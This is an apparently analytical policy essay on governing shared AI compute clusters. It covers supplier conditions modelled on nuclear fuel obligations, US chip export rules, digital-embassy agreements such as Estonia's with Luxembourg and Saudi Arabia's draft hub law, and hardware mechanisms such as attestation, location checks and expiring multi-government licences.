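Suppliers of nuclear fuel have long attached conditions that still apply after the fuel changes country and owner. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, a country that wants American nuclear material must generally promise not to use it in explosives, to accept international safeguards, and to get American consent before transferring or reprocessing it. Material covered by these promises carries an "obligation" to the supplier, as does any plutonium that a reactor produces from it. A single batch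 can carry obligations to several states.

Once a plant has mixed uranium from different countries, nobody can tell which country each part came from, so accountants track quantities instead. If a plant mixes 60 tonnes of uranium under an Australian obligation with 40 tonnes under none, and then draws off 10 tonnes, proportional accounting treats 6 of those 10 tonnes as carrying the Australian obligation. Some agreements also let companies swap obligations between equal amounts of equivalent material at different sites without shipping it.

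Inspectors can account for uranium because it lasts and can be weighed. An inspector can take a plant's opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with what is there. Apart from measurement error and known losses, the figures should match. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes such checks at a limited number of declared sites.

Like a fuel rod, an accelerator has a serial number and an inspector can count it, but an hour of its work leaves nothing to count. The example cluster provides 1.15 million accelerator-hours a day. If the operator's logs show that it spent all of Tuesday's hours on weather forecasts, an inspector who comes on Wednesday can confirm that the machines exist and that the site drew enough electricity, but not that they forecast the weather, because only the operator's records show who used the hours and for what.

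A trained model is also harder to track than plutonium, because a company can copy it in minutes and another developer can use its answers to train a different model. The diffusion rule nevertheless tried to control the weights of the most advanced closed models, including some that companies trained abroad on chips subject to American law, much as nuclear obligations cover plutonium produced from American fuel. BIS dropped this control in November 2026 along with the rest of the rule.

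Mixed supply would also make S's conditions harder to enforce. Suppose 60% of the example cluster's chips came from S and 40% from a supplier that set no conditions. The operator could record a forbidden tenant's work as having run on the 19,200 unconditioned chips, and S would have to examine the scheduler's logs to check. A false entry would let the work escape S's conditions, whereas a paper swap of uranium does little harm because the material on both sides normally stays under safeguards.

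The United States lost its position in India despite good accounts. It had agreed in 1963 to fuel the reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. In 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear device, Congress required buyers to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, and India refused. American deliveries stopped, and in 1982 France agreed to supply the fuel instead.

### The dispute over supplier conditions

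Defenders of chip conditions point first to misuse. When Gina Raimondo, then secretary of commerce, announced the diffusion rule, she argued that it would keep the most advanced AI technology away from foreign adversaries while the United States shared the benefits with its partners. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The company argued that the rule would do nothing for American security and would waste the country's technological advantage, which it attributed to innovation, competition and sharing technology with the world. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing the rule because it earns money from chips it sells abroad, but that does not make its argument wrong.

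The evidence of diversion is stronger than Nvidia's reply acknowledged. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, want to reward people who report smuggling. Rounds' office cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks, each with transactions of more than $100 million, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes a case in which American prosecutors allege that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummies, which would deceive an inspector who only read labels. These cases show that smugglers can get around the existing controls. They are weaker evidence for a limit on renting, since a smuggler who breaks one rule may break another.

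Supporters also value the bargaining power. CNAS argues that the country that leads in providing computing around the world will have great influence over the rules for its use. The reaction to the November rule gives this some support. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that the day after BIS announced it, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips. Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply. Wong also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so American officials would be checking at Singapore's invitation.

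Wong also criticized the evidence. Nvidia had attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of its chips were in use there, because most buyers with a Singapore address sent the chips straight to other countries. Sales figures greatly overstate how much computing Singapore has, but they also show why the US government worries about where the chips end up.

Opponents of the conditions argue that they make buyers dependent on a foreign government, which can later change the permitted uses of machines that cost billions of dollars. For example, BIS published a worldwide quota system and abandoned it within four months. According to the Federal Register (2025), it suspended another rule on end users for a year, only six weeks after publishing it. In November 2026 it extended its control to chips that buyers had installed under the old terms. The Treasury and the National Security Council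 directed the writing of that rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". President Trump was due in China the same week, and Josh Gilbert, a market analyst, suggested that the rule could serve as a bargaining chip there, in which case Washington might trade it away.

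This uncertainty costs money even if BIS eventually grants every licence. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects by companies with Chinese links to be months late. "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits," he said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. Given how expensive Phillips-Robins and colleagues found delays to be for data centres, a few months could cost an owner more than some fines.

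The long-term objection is that buyers will turn to other suppliers. CNAS supports controls but warns that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival suppliers. China has put close to $100 billion into its national chip fund. CNAS recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and supplying partners generously with less powerful computing under security conditions.

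Buyers currently have few alternatives. Telepolis describes Chinese accelerators as slower than American ones and says they use more power, and Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia's despite pressure from Beijing to buy domestic chips. That is why Singapore and Malaysia cooperated so quickly. But India managed with its own Param computers, although they did not match the best American machines. A country that mainly wants to answer its residents' questions or run its ministries' software could also manage with slower chips. American conditions are therefore likely to stop constraining such uses before they stop constraining the largest training runs.

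Buyers could also rent computing from an American cloud provider instead of owning chips. They would avoid the wait for a licence, but the company running their workloads would be under US jurisdiction. Hendrichs expects the November rule to affect operators with Chinese-owned customers most. In Singapore, he expects it to also affect anyone who wants to own chips, such as telecom companies, research institutes and national AI projects. He thinks it will affect companies that rent from an American provider less.

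## Hosting computing under another state's law

A government that runs its software in another state normally has to accept that state's law. Some host states now offer an exception called a digital embassy, which is computing or data hosted in one state under an agreement or law that applies another state's law to it. The state that receives this protection is the guest state. A host may promise to let the guest's law govern what happens inside, to keep its own officials out, or both. These promises are separate, though people often speak as if one implied the other.

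The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 protects the premises and archives of diplomatic missions, but a digital embassy is not a diplomatic mission, and it is doubtful whether a host state would have to give a digital embassy's servers the same protection. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* reports that Estonia, the first country to try a digital embassy, negotiated a separate treaty because it did not want to test the question in court.

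A data-residency promise, in which a cloud company agrees to keep a customer's data in a particular country, gives weaker protection because that country's police can still search the data with a warrant. Similarly, a foreign government that rents a room under an ordinary lease can enforce its right to the room against the landlord, but it can't use the lease to stop a search ordered by a judge.

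The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes a data embassy, a legally protected backup of a state's critical records, from a digital embassy, which may also run live systems and sometimes AI workloads. By its definition, a digital embassy requires legal protection, a trusted host and technical control, so renting accelerators abroad is not enough.

### The agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg

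Estonia depends heavily on online government, and it suffered large cyberattacks in 2007. On 20 June 2017 it signed an agreement to keep data and information systems in Luxembourg, in a data centre that Luxembourg's government owns, according to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation. GovInsider's *Estonia sets up “data embassy” in Luxembourg* lists some of the ten databases that Estonia planned to store there first, including the treasury's information system and the registers of pensions, businesses and identity documents. Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a legal paper, which describes the site as hosting and running both datasets and essential services.

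The bill that put the agreement before Luxembourg's parliament, Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), includes the full text. Its main terms are:

- Entry: no Luxembourg official, including judges, soldiers and police, may enter the room without Estonia's approval. The agreement presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that endangers safety and requires immediate action.
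- Legal process: nobody may search or seize the room, and the equipment and software licences that Estonia installs are immune from every form of legal process.
- Data: everything Estonia stores there counts as its archives, which are inviolable.
- Communications: Estonia may encrypt its traffic, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict it.
- Duties of the host: Luxembourg must provide the room in full working condition for an agreed rent, give Estonia's representative access, and protect the room as well as it protects its own facilities.
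- Use: Estonia may not use the room in ways incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law.
- Disputes: if negotiation fails, three arbitrators make a binding decision.
- Ending: either state can terminate the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand over the equipment and archives only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them like its own archives.

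The last duty would matter most if an invader had occupied Estonia and its nominee asked for the servers.

Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg does not replace Luxembourg's law with Estonia's inside the data centre, although Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews (2019) that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". International and EU law govern the agreement, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg's law. Luxembourg's government wrote in its explanatory memorandum that the data centre is not an embassy in any legal or diplomatic sense, that the Vienna Convention does not apply, and that the agreement gives individuals no immunity. Luxembourg's police could therefore arrest an Estonian administrator who committed a crime there once the administrator had left, but they could not search the servers for evidence without Estonia's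 approval.

Luxembourg therefore kept most of its power to make rules but gave up most of its power to enforce them inside the server room. This is probably enough for a backup of pension records. Estonia can already make rules for its own officials and records wherever they are, so its main legal worry is that someone else might gain access to the servers.

Ukraine is seeking similar protection but claims less jurisdiction. Finance.ua reported in October 2026 that Ukraine was planning a data centre abroad with a status like an embassy's, and was negotiating with Luxembourg and other countries. Vitalii Balashov, a deputy minister for digital transformation, said that Ukrainian law would not apply on the site. The plan also requires copies of the data to stay in Ukraine, so the records would survive the loss of the foreign site.

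Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, which the Tony Blair Institute describes as more limited. A second small state has therefore adopted the model, but with the same host. Luxembourg has an unusually strong interest in honouring these agreements because it wants to be known as a centre of digital trust, and it had little reason to fear what either guest state would do with the machines.

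### A treaty or a host's own statute

A treaty is slow to negotiate and protects only the states that sign it. A host state can instead pass a statute that lets foreign customers' own law govern the computing it hosts for them. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, observes that a statute can take effect faster, while a treaty offers strong inviolability and protections similar to a diplomatic mission's.

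The routes also differ in how easily the host can withdraw or change the terms. Luxembourg can leave its agreement with Estonia only with two years' notice, and it cannot change the terms alone. A legislature can amend its own statute whenever it has the votes. A guest that relied on the statute may then have a claim for compensation, but the host may have made no commitment to the guest's government.

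Bahrain has a statute that, according to the Forum, lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own laws to designated cloud environments, with approvals case by case. Swiss law, for example, can continue to apply to data in Bahrain. The statute is evidence that a state is willing to make this offer, but the Forum's account is too brief to establish what a Bahraini court could still order or how a customer would leave. Swiss law also could not have protected data from the Iranian attack on the AWS data centre in Bahrain.

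Saudi Arabia has proposed a more detailed statute. Its telecommunications regulator consulted the public on a draft Global AI Hub Law from 14 April to 14 May 2025, as CST (2025) announced. The draft has not become law, according to CMS's undated guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, and the Forum still called it a draft in May 2026. It would create three kinds of "hub", each either a whole data centre or a physically separate part of one, but despite its name it would not regulate AI.

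Under Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, a foreign government would use a private hub to host its own systems for its own use. In an extended hub, an operator would host systems for itself or its subscribers under the law of a guest state. In a virtual hub, a Saudi-registered company would serve foreign customers, and each customer's content would fall under the law of a state where that customer is domiciled or incorporated. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) explains that private and extended hubs require an agreement between the two states, but a virtual hub may need only Saudi approval of the foreign state.

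| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates it | The guest government | An approved operator, Saudi or foreign | A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Whose law applies inside | The guest state's | The guest state's | For content, the law of the customer's approved home state |
| Agreement between states | Required | Required | Not necessarily |
| Immunities | Like a diplomatic mission's, within the agreement | Unclear | None specified |

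Lawyers disagree about immunities in extended hubs. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording unclear, while Al Tamimi (2025) reads it as applying the rules for private hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. The question matters most to companies, because a cloud provider backed by a foreign government would probably choose an extended hub. Al Tamimi also notes that an operator remains subject to Saudi law outside the hub unless it has a specific exemption. A Saudi judge who could not send police into the data hall might still have authority over the operator's Riyadh office, where someone may have an administrator password.

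### What Saudi courts and ministers could do

The virtual hub gives another state the most legal authority, at least on paper. The foreign state's courts and public authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over customer content, including software and data. They could order the provider to produce, disclose or preserve it, as Bird & Bird's *KSA* explains, and Saudi authorities would help enforce those orders. Under the *Lotus* rule, a state normally cannot enforce its courts' orders on another state's territory, but here Saudi Arabia would have consented in advance.

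These orders concern content, which would presumably include a model's weights but would not include time on an accelerator. A court in A could order a provider to preserve its tenant's half-trained model, but it doesn't follow from the summaries of the draft that the court could order the provider to finish the training on 24,000 machines. Virtual hubs would also put the same machines under more states' laws. If two hospitals, one from A and one from B, trained a model together, the provider would have to decide whose law applied to the result.

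Saudi Arabia would keep considerable power over the computing it hosts. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with 'AI hub' law* quotes the draft's exception for virtual hubs. The authorities could act, without having to prove actual harm, if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing content could constitute "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state" or interference in another state's internal affairs.

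Saudi officials could also enter a hub in an emergency. *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* (Singh, 2025) lists fires, floods and cybersecurity threats as examples. Cybersecurity threats are a much broader category than fires, because almost any serious dispute over what a data centre is doing could involve one.

The Council of Ministers could terminate any arrangement in order to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest state ended. The law's protections would then last another 120 days, or longer if the termination notice allowed it, so that customers could move their data and services. Luxembourg's notice period is about six times as long.

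A government can copy a database in much less than 120 days, but replacing a large cluster takes far longer. Even Estonia's 24 months would be too short to build a new site in Germany, given the building times that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated. A guest with a large cluster would therefore depend on finding spare machines elsewhere while everyone knew that it had to move.

The draft may also have been meant to help Saudi Arabia get AI chips. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that analysts and industry insiders expected embassy status for foreign computer systems to help the kingdom obtain chips subject to US export controls. A Saudi statute cannot change American licensing rules, and export law would still treat the chips as being in Saudi Arabia. At most, US officials deciding whether to grant a licence might be reassured by having an American operator under American law.

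### What the supporters propose

The World Economic Forum's proposed Global Framework for Innovative and Trusted Digital Embassies has five dimensions: political commitment, the legal basis and scope of the agreement, data management, technical safeguards, and operational rules.

Political commitment means choosing a trusted partner and maintaining the arrangement when governments change. The agreement should settle immunities, disputes, access, disclosure and commercial use. For data management, the guest would decide which classes of data may go abroad, the parties would log every access request from the host, and an independent body such as a joint commission would review the records. Technical safeguards would isolate the guest's workloads and allow them to be moved to another provider. Operators would rehearse outages and commission independent audits.

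Most of these requirements are sensible but protect the guest from the host or the provider. The Forum also recommends AI safety evaluations suited to the sensitivity of the workload, but it doesn't specify who may stop a job that fails one. A host considering 24,000 accelerators under foreign law would want to settle who has that authority first.

The Tony Blair Institute sorts digital embassies into four tiers: preserving data, restoring technical systems abroad, keeping government services running when the domestic administration cannot, and providing access to computing, cloud services or AI that a state cannot provide at home. The institute regards Estonia's arrangement as a way to survive a disaster and cautions against treating it as a general solution to sovereignty. It recommends that the guest state never delegate certain functions, including control of encryption keys and access.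 It also recommends that governments check subcontractors and software-update channels, and test how the arrangement would hold up under sanctions and armed conflict.

Both papers come from organisations with a stake in the idea. Bain sells advice to governments and companies that make such investments, and the Forum invites governments to work with it on the framework. The Tony Blair Institute also advises governments, and it addresses its paper to possible hosts and guests. All three organisations have more reason to explain how to build a digital embassy than to advise against one, though this doesn't make their advice wrong.

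In *Data embassies*, an August 2026 article in Internet Policy Review, Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru warns that countries in the Global South could import a familiar kind of dependence under the name of sovereignty. The warning applies more strongly to AI computing than to records. Estonia keeps its main systems at home and would lose only a backup if Luxembourg turned hostile. A country that rented all its AI capacity abroad would have none left if its host did the same, whatever law applied to the data centre.

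### Four events at the example cluster

Suppose the government of A signs an agreement with H that copies Estonia's and covers a separate hall containing half of the example cluster. The tenant from A trains its model there. The company from O still owns the accelerators, and the company from S still operates them.

The agreement would protect very little here if A and H copied it word for word. It gives immunity to equipment that Estonia owns and data that the Estonian state stores, but here a company from O owns the machines and a private tenant owns the data. We therefore assume that A and H extend the protection to both.

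In the first event, a judge in H investigating a fraud orders the police to copy the tenant's disks. This is the case the Estonian agreement handles best. The police must stay outside, and A can go to arbitration if they don't. But the judge may be able to question the operator's staff elsewhere in H. S could also demand the same data from the operator at home, under a law like the CLOUD Act, because S has promised nothing to A or H.

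Next, a drought empties H's reservoirs, and the grid can supply only 70 of the site's 100 MW, whichever state's law applies. Luxembourg's duty to provide a room in full working condition gives Estonia a basis for complaint, but their agreement includes no express priority for electricity. If A had negotiated such a priority, the tenant from B would bear the whole shortage and keep only 20 of its 50 MW, enough for 9,600 accelerators. Protecting one tenant can thus make the site much less reliable for the others. The Forum suggests time-limited guarantees against surges in the host's own demand, so that both tenants would at least know how long the priority could last.

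Then S withdraws the licence for the chips. A and H cannot cancel S's export law by agreeing to apply A's law in the hall. S can stop deliveries of new chips and parts, and it can order the operator to stop work on the existing ones. The agreement could also make S less willing to grant a licence. S would need permission from both A and H to inspect the machines. If S suspected A of diverting them, H's police could not seize them at S's request without breaking the agreement.

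Finally, H's intelligence service concludes that A is using the hall to break into H's military networks. Under the copied text, such use would probably breach A's duty to respect international law and the agreement's purpose. But H's officials could not lawfully enter the hall to check, and they could not read or restrict its encrypted traffic. The presumption of consent in emergencies might help if the intrusion threatened safety, but A would dispute that.

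Arbitration would be too slow. Either state can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint missing arbitrators, but only three months after the request for arbitration, so the tenant's two-month training run could be over before the tribunal had all its members. Terminating the agreement would take two years, and H would almost certainly cut the power long before then and argue about the law later.

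| Event | What the change in legal status does | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| H's court orders a search | Keeps H's police out of the hall | Protection for staff and data outside it |
| H runs short of electricity | Almost nothing | An agreed order of cuts, generators and capacity elsewhere |
| S withdraws the licence | Nothing that binds S | S's agreement, preferably before the chips arrive |
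| H considers the use hostile | Restricts H's lawful response | Limits on use and a quick way to check them |

The Saudi draft would change the last row most. In a virtual hub, Saudi officials could act as soon as they reasonably considered the processing harmful, so the host could lawfully intervene without breaking its promise. The guest would therefore have less protection against a host that disliked its work for political reasons. A's government could reduce that risk by requiring H to give reasons and pay compensation for a mistaken order, but H would still physically control the site.

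### From stored records to large-scale computation

The Estonian agreement protects the contents of the room by classifying them as archives. This suits a business register, which does Luxembourg no harm by being stored there. Luxembourg can promise not to inspect the contents because it has little to fear from them.

A large cluster can affect people outside it while its contents remain secret. A workload might enter a hospital's network in H or analyse the movements of H's army. Inviolability was designed to keep outsiders out of an archive, but with a cluster H would worry about what came out. If H gave computation the same immunity without further conditions, it would give up its lawful means of investigating a machine that might be acting on H's own people.

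The harm might instead fall on a third state, which signed neither the agreement nor the lease. It would have a claim under its own law because of the effects on its territory, but it could not ask H's police to seize evidence that H had promised not to touch. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. H might plead ignorance because it had agreed not to inspect, but that plea would be less convincing once the injured state had complained.

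The exceptions in the existing texts address part of this problem. Estonia must respect international law when using the room, and the Saudi draft explicitly covers harm to "any other state". Neither exception gives the host a reliable way to find out what a workload is doing. Saudi officials might intervene on mere suspicion, while Luxembourg would have to wait for outside evidence.

Immunity for stored material carries over quite well. Model weights, training data and encryption keys are files, and a host can promise not to search or copy them for the same reasons that it protects a pension register. Running workloads needs separate terms. The guest could accept a list of forbidden targets and let independent auditors check the operator's records, perhaps with help from confidential computing. The host could have the right to impose a 72-hour pause, like the one suggested earlier for large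 training runs, while the auditors investigated a complaint, but it would have no right to open the files.

If H wrongly used that right against the tenant from A, the tenant could still take a copy of its half-trained model out of the country and continue training it elsewhere if it could find the machines.

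## Enforcing use rules on machines that someone else holds

H can stop the tenant's work by sending someone to switch off the machines. The other four governments have nobody in the building, so their decisions about the example cluster take effect only if the operator carries them out or the chips won't work without permission. Operators already admit, refuse and keep records of customers every day, but chips that need permission from several governments have been proposed and not yet built.

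### The operator as gatekeeper

Governments often make private companies enforce public rules. Heim and colleagues give the example of airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding to some people. They propose similar duties for cloud companies that run large AI workloads, along with a duty to protect the models on their machines from theft.

At the example cluster, a customer check would establish who owns the tenant, who manages it and what it says it will use the machines for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which the provider then adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at code or data. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 10²⁶ operations take 69 million accelerator-hours. The tenant from A, using half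 of the cluster, would reach a quarter of that total after 30 days and half after 60. S would have weeks to ask what the tenant planned, and the operator could suspend the account if the tenant did not answer.

For inference, the main AI services already have most of these tools. Ansari's separate taxonomy of inference controls, published in September 2026, compares the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. All four record how much each request uses, tie it to an account, cap the account's use and can withdraw access. They also offer some control over the region where a request runs, though their records show where the provider sent the request, not a measurement of the chip's location. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. It took 54 days to record the Medicare intrusion, and if an investigation began that long after a customer's misuse, those logs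 would be gone.

A customer refused by one provider can try another, and a company that runs its own machines doesn't need a provider. The tools also depend on an honest operator. If H replaced the operator with its own staff, it could falsify the usage records. Ansari rates none of the twenty inference controls as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself.

### Evidence signed by the chip

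Confidential computing reduces the need to trust the operator. It keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, which the site's administrators cannot read. A distant party checks that part through attestation, a signed report from the hardware on what it is and what software it runs. Suppose the tenant from A stores its model weights in H in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key at home:

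1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret key into each chip and vouches for the public key that matches it.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the low-level software that runs it) carries a valid signature.
3. The tenant sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The system calculates a measurement of the software it has loaded. This is a short number that comes out differently if anyone changes the software.
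5. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and the random number.
6. The tenant checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program it approved.
7. If they match, the tenant sends the decryption key to the protected part of the machine. If they don't, the key stays in A.

The last step lets someone in another country enforce a rule, because the model cannot run on that machine until that person is satisfied with the report. That person need not be the tenant. S could require, as a condition of the chip licence, that an auditor hold the key and release it only to a program with certain safeguards. This would give the auditor authority over the use of one model but not over the machines, since H could still use them for other work with different software.

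H could still count the machines in use, measure how much electricity they draw, and observe when and how much data enters and leaves the building. It could also cut the power or the network connection at any time. If the protection works, H could not read the weights or the users' questions, and it could not substitute another program without changing the report.

All these protections, including the ones described below, are weaker against someone who physically holds the chips. Ansari therefore argues against demanding tamper-proof hardware. He prefers the standard used in nuclear inspections, under which cheating should be more burdensome than complying for most parties, and any attempt by a state should leave traces that inspectors can find.

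Scale is a more immediate problem. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, noted that confidential computing did not yet cover workloads spread over several GPUs, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would. In April 2026 Ansari still treated this as the central limitation. Confidential computing can cover a safety test on one chip but not a training run on 24,000. Ordinary users of AI services can't rely on attestation either. Google, for example, sells confidential machines through its cloud, but its Gemini service does not let customers check that a reply came from one. Ansari attributes this gap to the companies' product decisions, because the technology exists.

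### Judging a workload from outside

A government without access to the software can look for physical signs of what the machines are doing. A large training run draws high, steady power for weeks, and a site's electricity meter can show that a big cluster is busy. However, a small run on a large cluster is hard to detect this way. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, equal to 0.15% of the 2.4 million the example cluster uses daily. A meter also cannot distinguish a large AI training run from a climate simulation that keeps the same chips equally busy.

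An operator has better data, including power use, network traffic, memory traffic and the activity of the processor cores. Researchers have trained classifiers on these data that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. When training jobs are rare, however, most of the jobs a classifier flags can be something else. Suppose a cluster runs 10,000 jobs in a month, 100 of them training jobs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It catches 95 training jobs and misses 5, but it also flags 495 other jobs, so only about one flagged job in six is training. The operator would use the result to decide which customers to question, but could not fairly close an account on that basis alone. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work.

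Network traffic can be used to restrict training as well as detect it. In training, chips constantly exchange gradients, the corrections that each has calculated for the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). In a text service, only the questions and answers need to enter and leave a group of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest groups of perhaps 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The example cluster would become 375 such groups, able to serve customers but poorly suited to training one large model together. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code. The barrier is weakening, however, because newer training methods need far less communication. Developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary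 internet connections.

A verifier gets stronger evidence if the tenant declares the code it runs. The tenant records what each job does and with what data, and the verifier repeats selected parts in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. The verifier then adds up the hours it has confirmed and checks whether the remaining hours would be enough for a forbidden run. If the verifier could account for 85% of the accelerator-hours at the example cluster, the remaining 15% would take about 400 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only 40 days to perform 10²⁵. A lower threshold therefore requires the verifier to confirm more of the cluster's work. Scher and Thiergart concede that a data centre trusted by rival states is "a tall order".

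These methods can distinguish training from inference because the two use the machines differently. But harmless and harmful work often use them in the same way, so measuring power and traffic would not distinguish between the two network tests run by the tenant from B. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that misuse often lies in what someone does with a result, which no measurement at the chip can reveal. Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart, since reinforcement learning already alternates between them.

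### Checking where a chip is

A chip's location is easier to verify than its use. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may have caused the delay. In practice the method can usually identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

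Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. From a successful check, S would learn that the accelerators were still in or near H, but not who was using them.

Congress may soon require some evidence of where chips are. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

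The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. It does not require location tracking or remote shutdown, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count as a mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) argues that audits should instead be random or come at very short notice, because a site that expects inspectors can move things before they arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but this is a practical point, and nuclear inspectors already work this way.

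The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking provisions "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member, seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster recalled the company's technical staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, so the claim rests on one supporter's account, though it fits the low cost estimate.

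### Licences that run out

Knowing that a chip has moved does not stop it from running. A remote "off" command is unreliable because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block the command. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires unless someone renews it.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a circuit that lets a chip run only while it has an allowance from an outside authority. The allowance starts at zero. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority, probably through the owner. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it. The chip checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance. Every operation uses one unit, and the chip stops when none are left. Because each licence matches a single random number, the owner cannot use it twice. Petrie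 would spread thousands of copies of the circuit across each chip, each controlling a small but essential function. Ten thousand copies would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

Other designs are simpler or less strict. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a meter in the chip's firmware that counts clock cycles. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip may keep working at reduced capacity after its licence runs out. Ansari describes a design from RAND, an American research institute, that leaves such a chip with 1% of its performance. At that speed, the example cluster could do the work of 480 normal accelerators, and a 60-day training run would take more than 16 years.

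Refusing to renew a licence of this kind stops a weather forecast as well as a large training run, because the circuit counts operations without distinguishing what they are for. To tie a licence to a use class, the hardware needs some information about the job. Petrie and colleagues propose a "guarantee processor", a second processor that shares a sealed case with the AI chip and handles everything going in and out. Each one would count the operations behind an intermediate result and pass the count on with the result as a signed receipt. By adding up the receipts, the processors could block a training run that was about to pass 10²⁶ operations without a licence, but they could not identify who ultimately benefits from the model.

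### Three signatures out of five

Suppose the example cluster had guarantee processors, and its five governments had agreed on a quorum of three for large training runs. Each government keeps a private signing key in its own country. The processors hold the five matching public keys and accept a licence with at least three valid signatures.

The tenant from A asks for the whole cluster for 60 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Each licence the governments issue covers a week's work, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the run needs nine. A, O and S sign the first four. H refuses and B does not answer. In the fourth week S learns that the tenant has skipped a promised safety test, and does not sign the fifth licence. On day 28 the licensed operations run out and training stops, 46% complete, without anyone entering the building.

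B can now restart the run with one signature, although its silence had made no difference for a month. Until the run restarts, 48,000 accelerators stand idle unless the processors allow other work. The idle time costs $5.5 million to $11.5 million a day at the two rental prices used earlier, so B could ask a high price for its signature.

The rules on the processors could expire too. Aarne and Petrie suggest a system in which every approving state must sign a change to the rules, each version lasts about three months, and a majority can extend the current version if the states cannot agree on a new one. Applied to the five governments, this would work as follows:

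| What needs renewal | Signatures required | If too few governments sign |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for the large run | Three of five | The run stops when its allowance is used up |
| A new version of the rules | All five | The old version stays in force until it expires |
| An extension of the old version | Three of five | The chips lock, or fall back to a basic set of permitted uses |

Requiring a majority of the five governments to sign an extension prevents two abuses, unless governments collude. If all five had to sign, any one of them could threaten to shut down every chip to win a concession elsewhere. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly sign a stricter new version and secretly keep extending the old one for its own machines.

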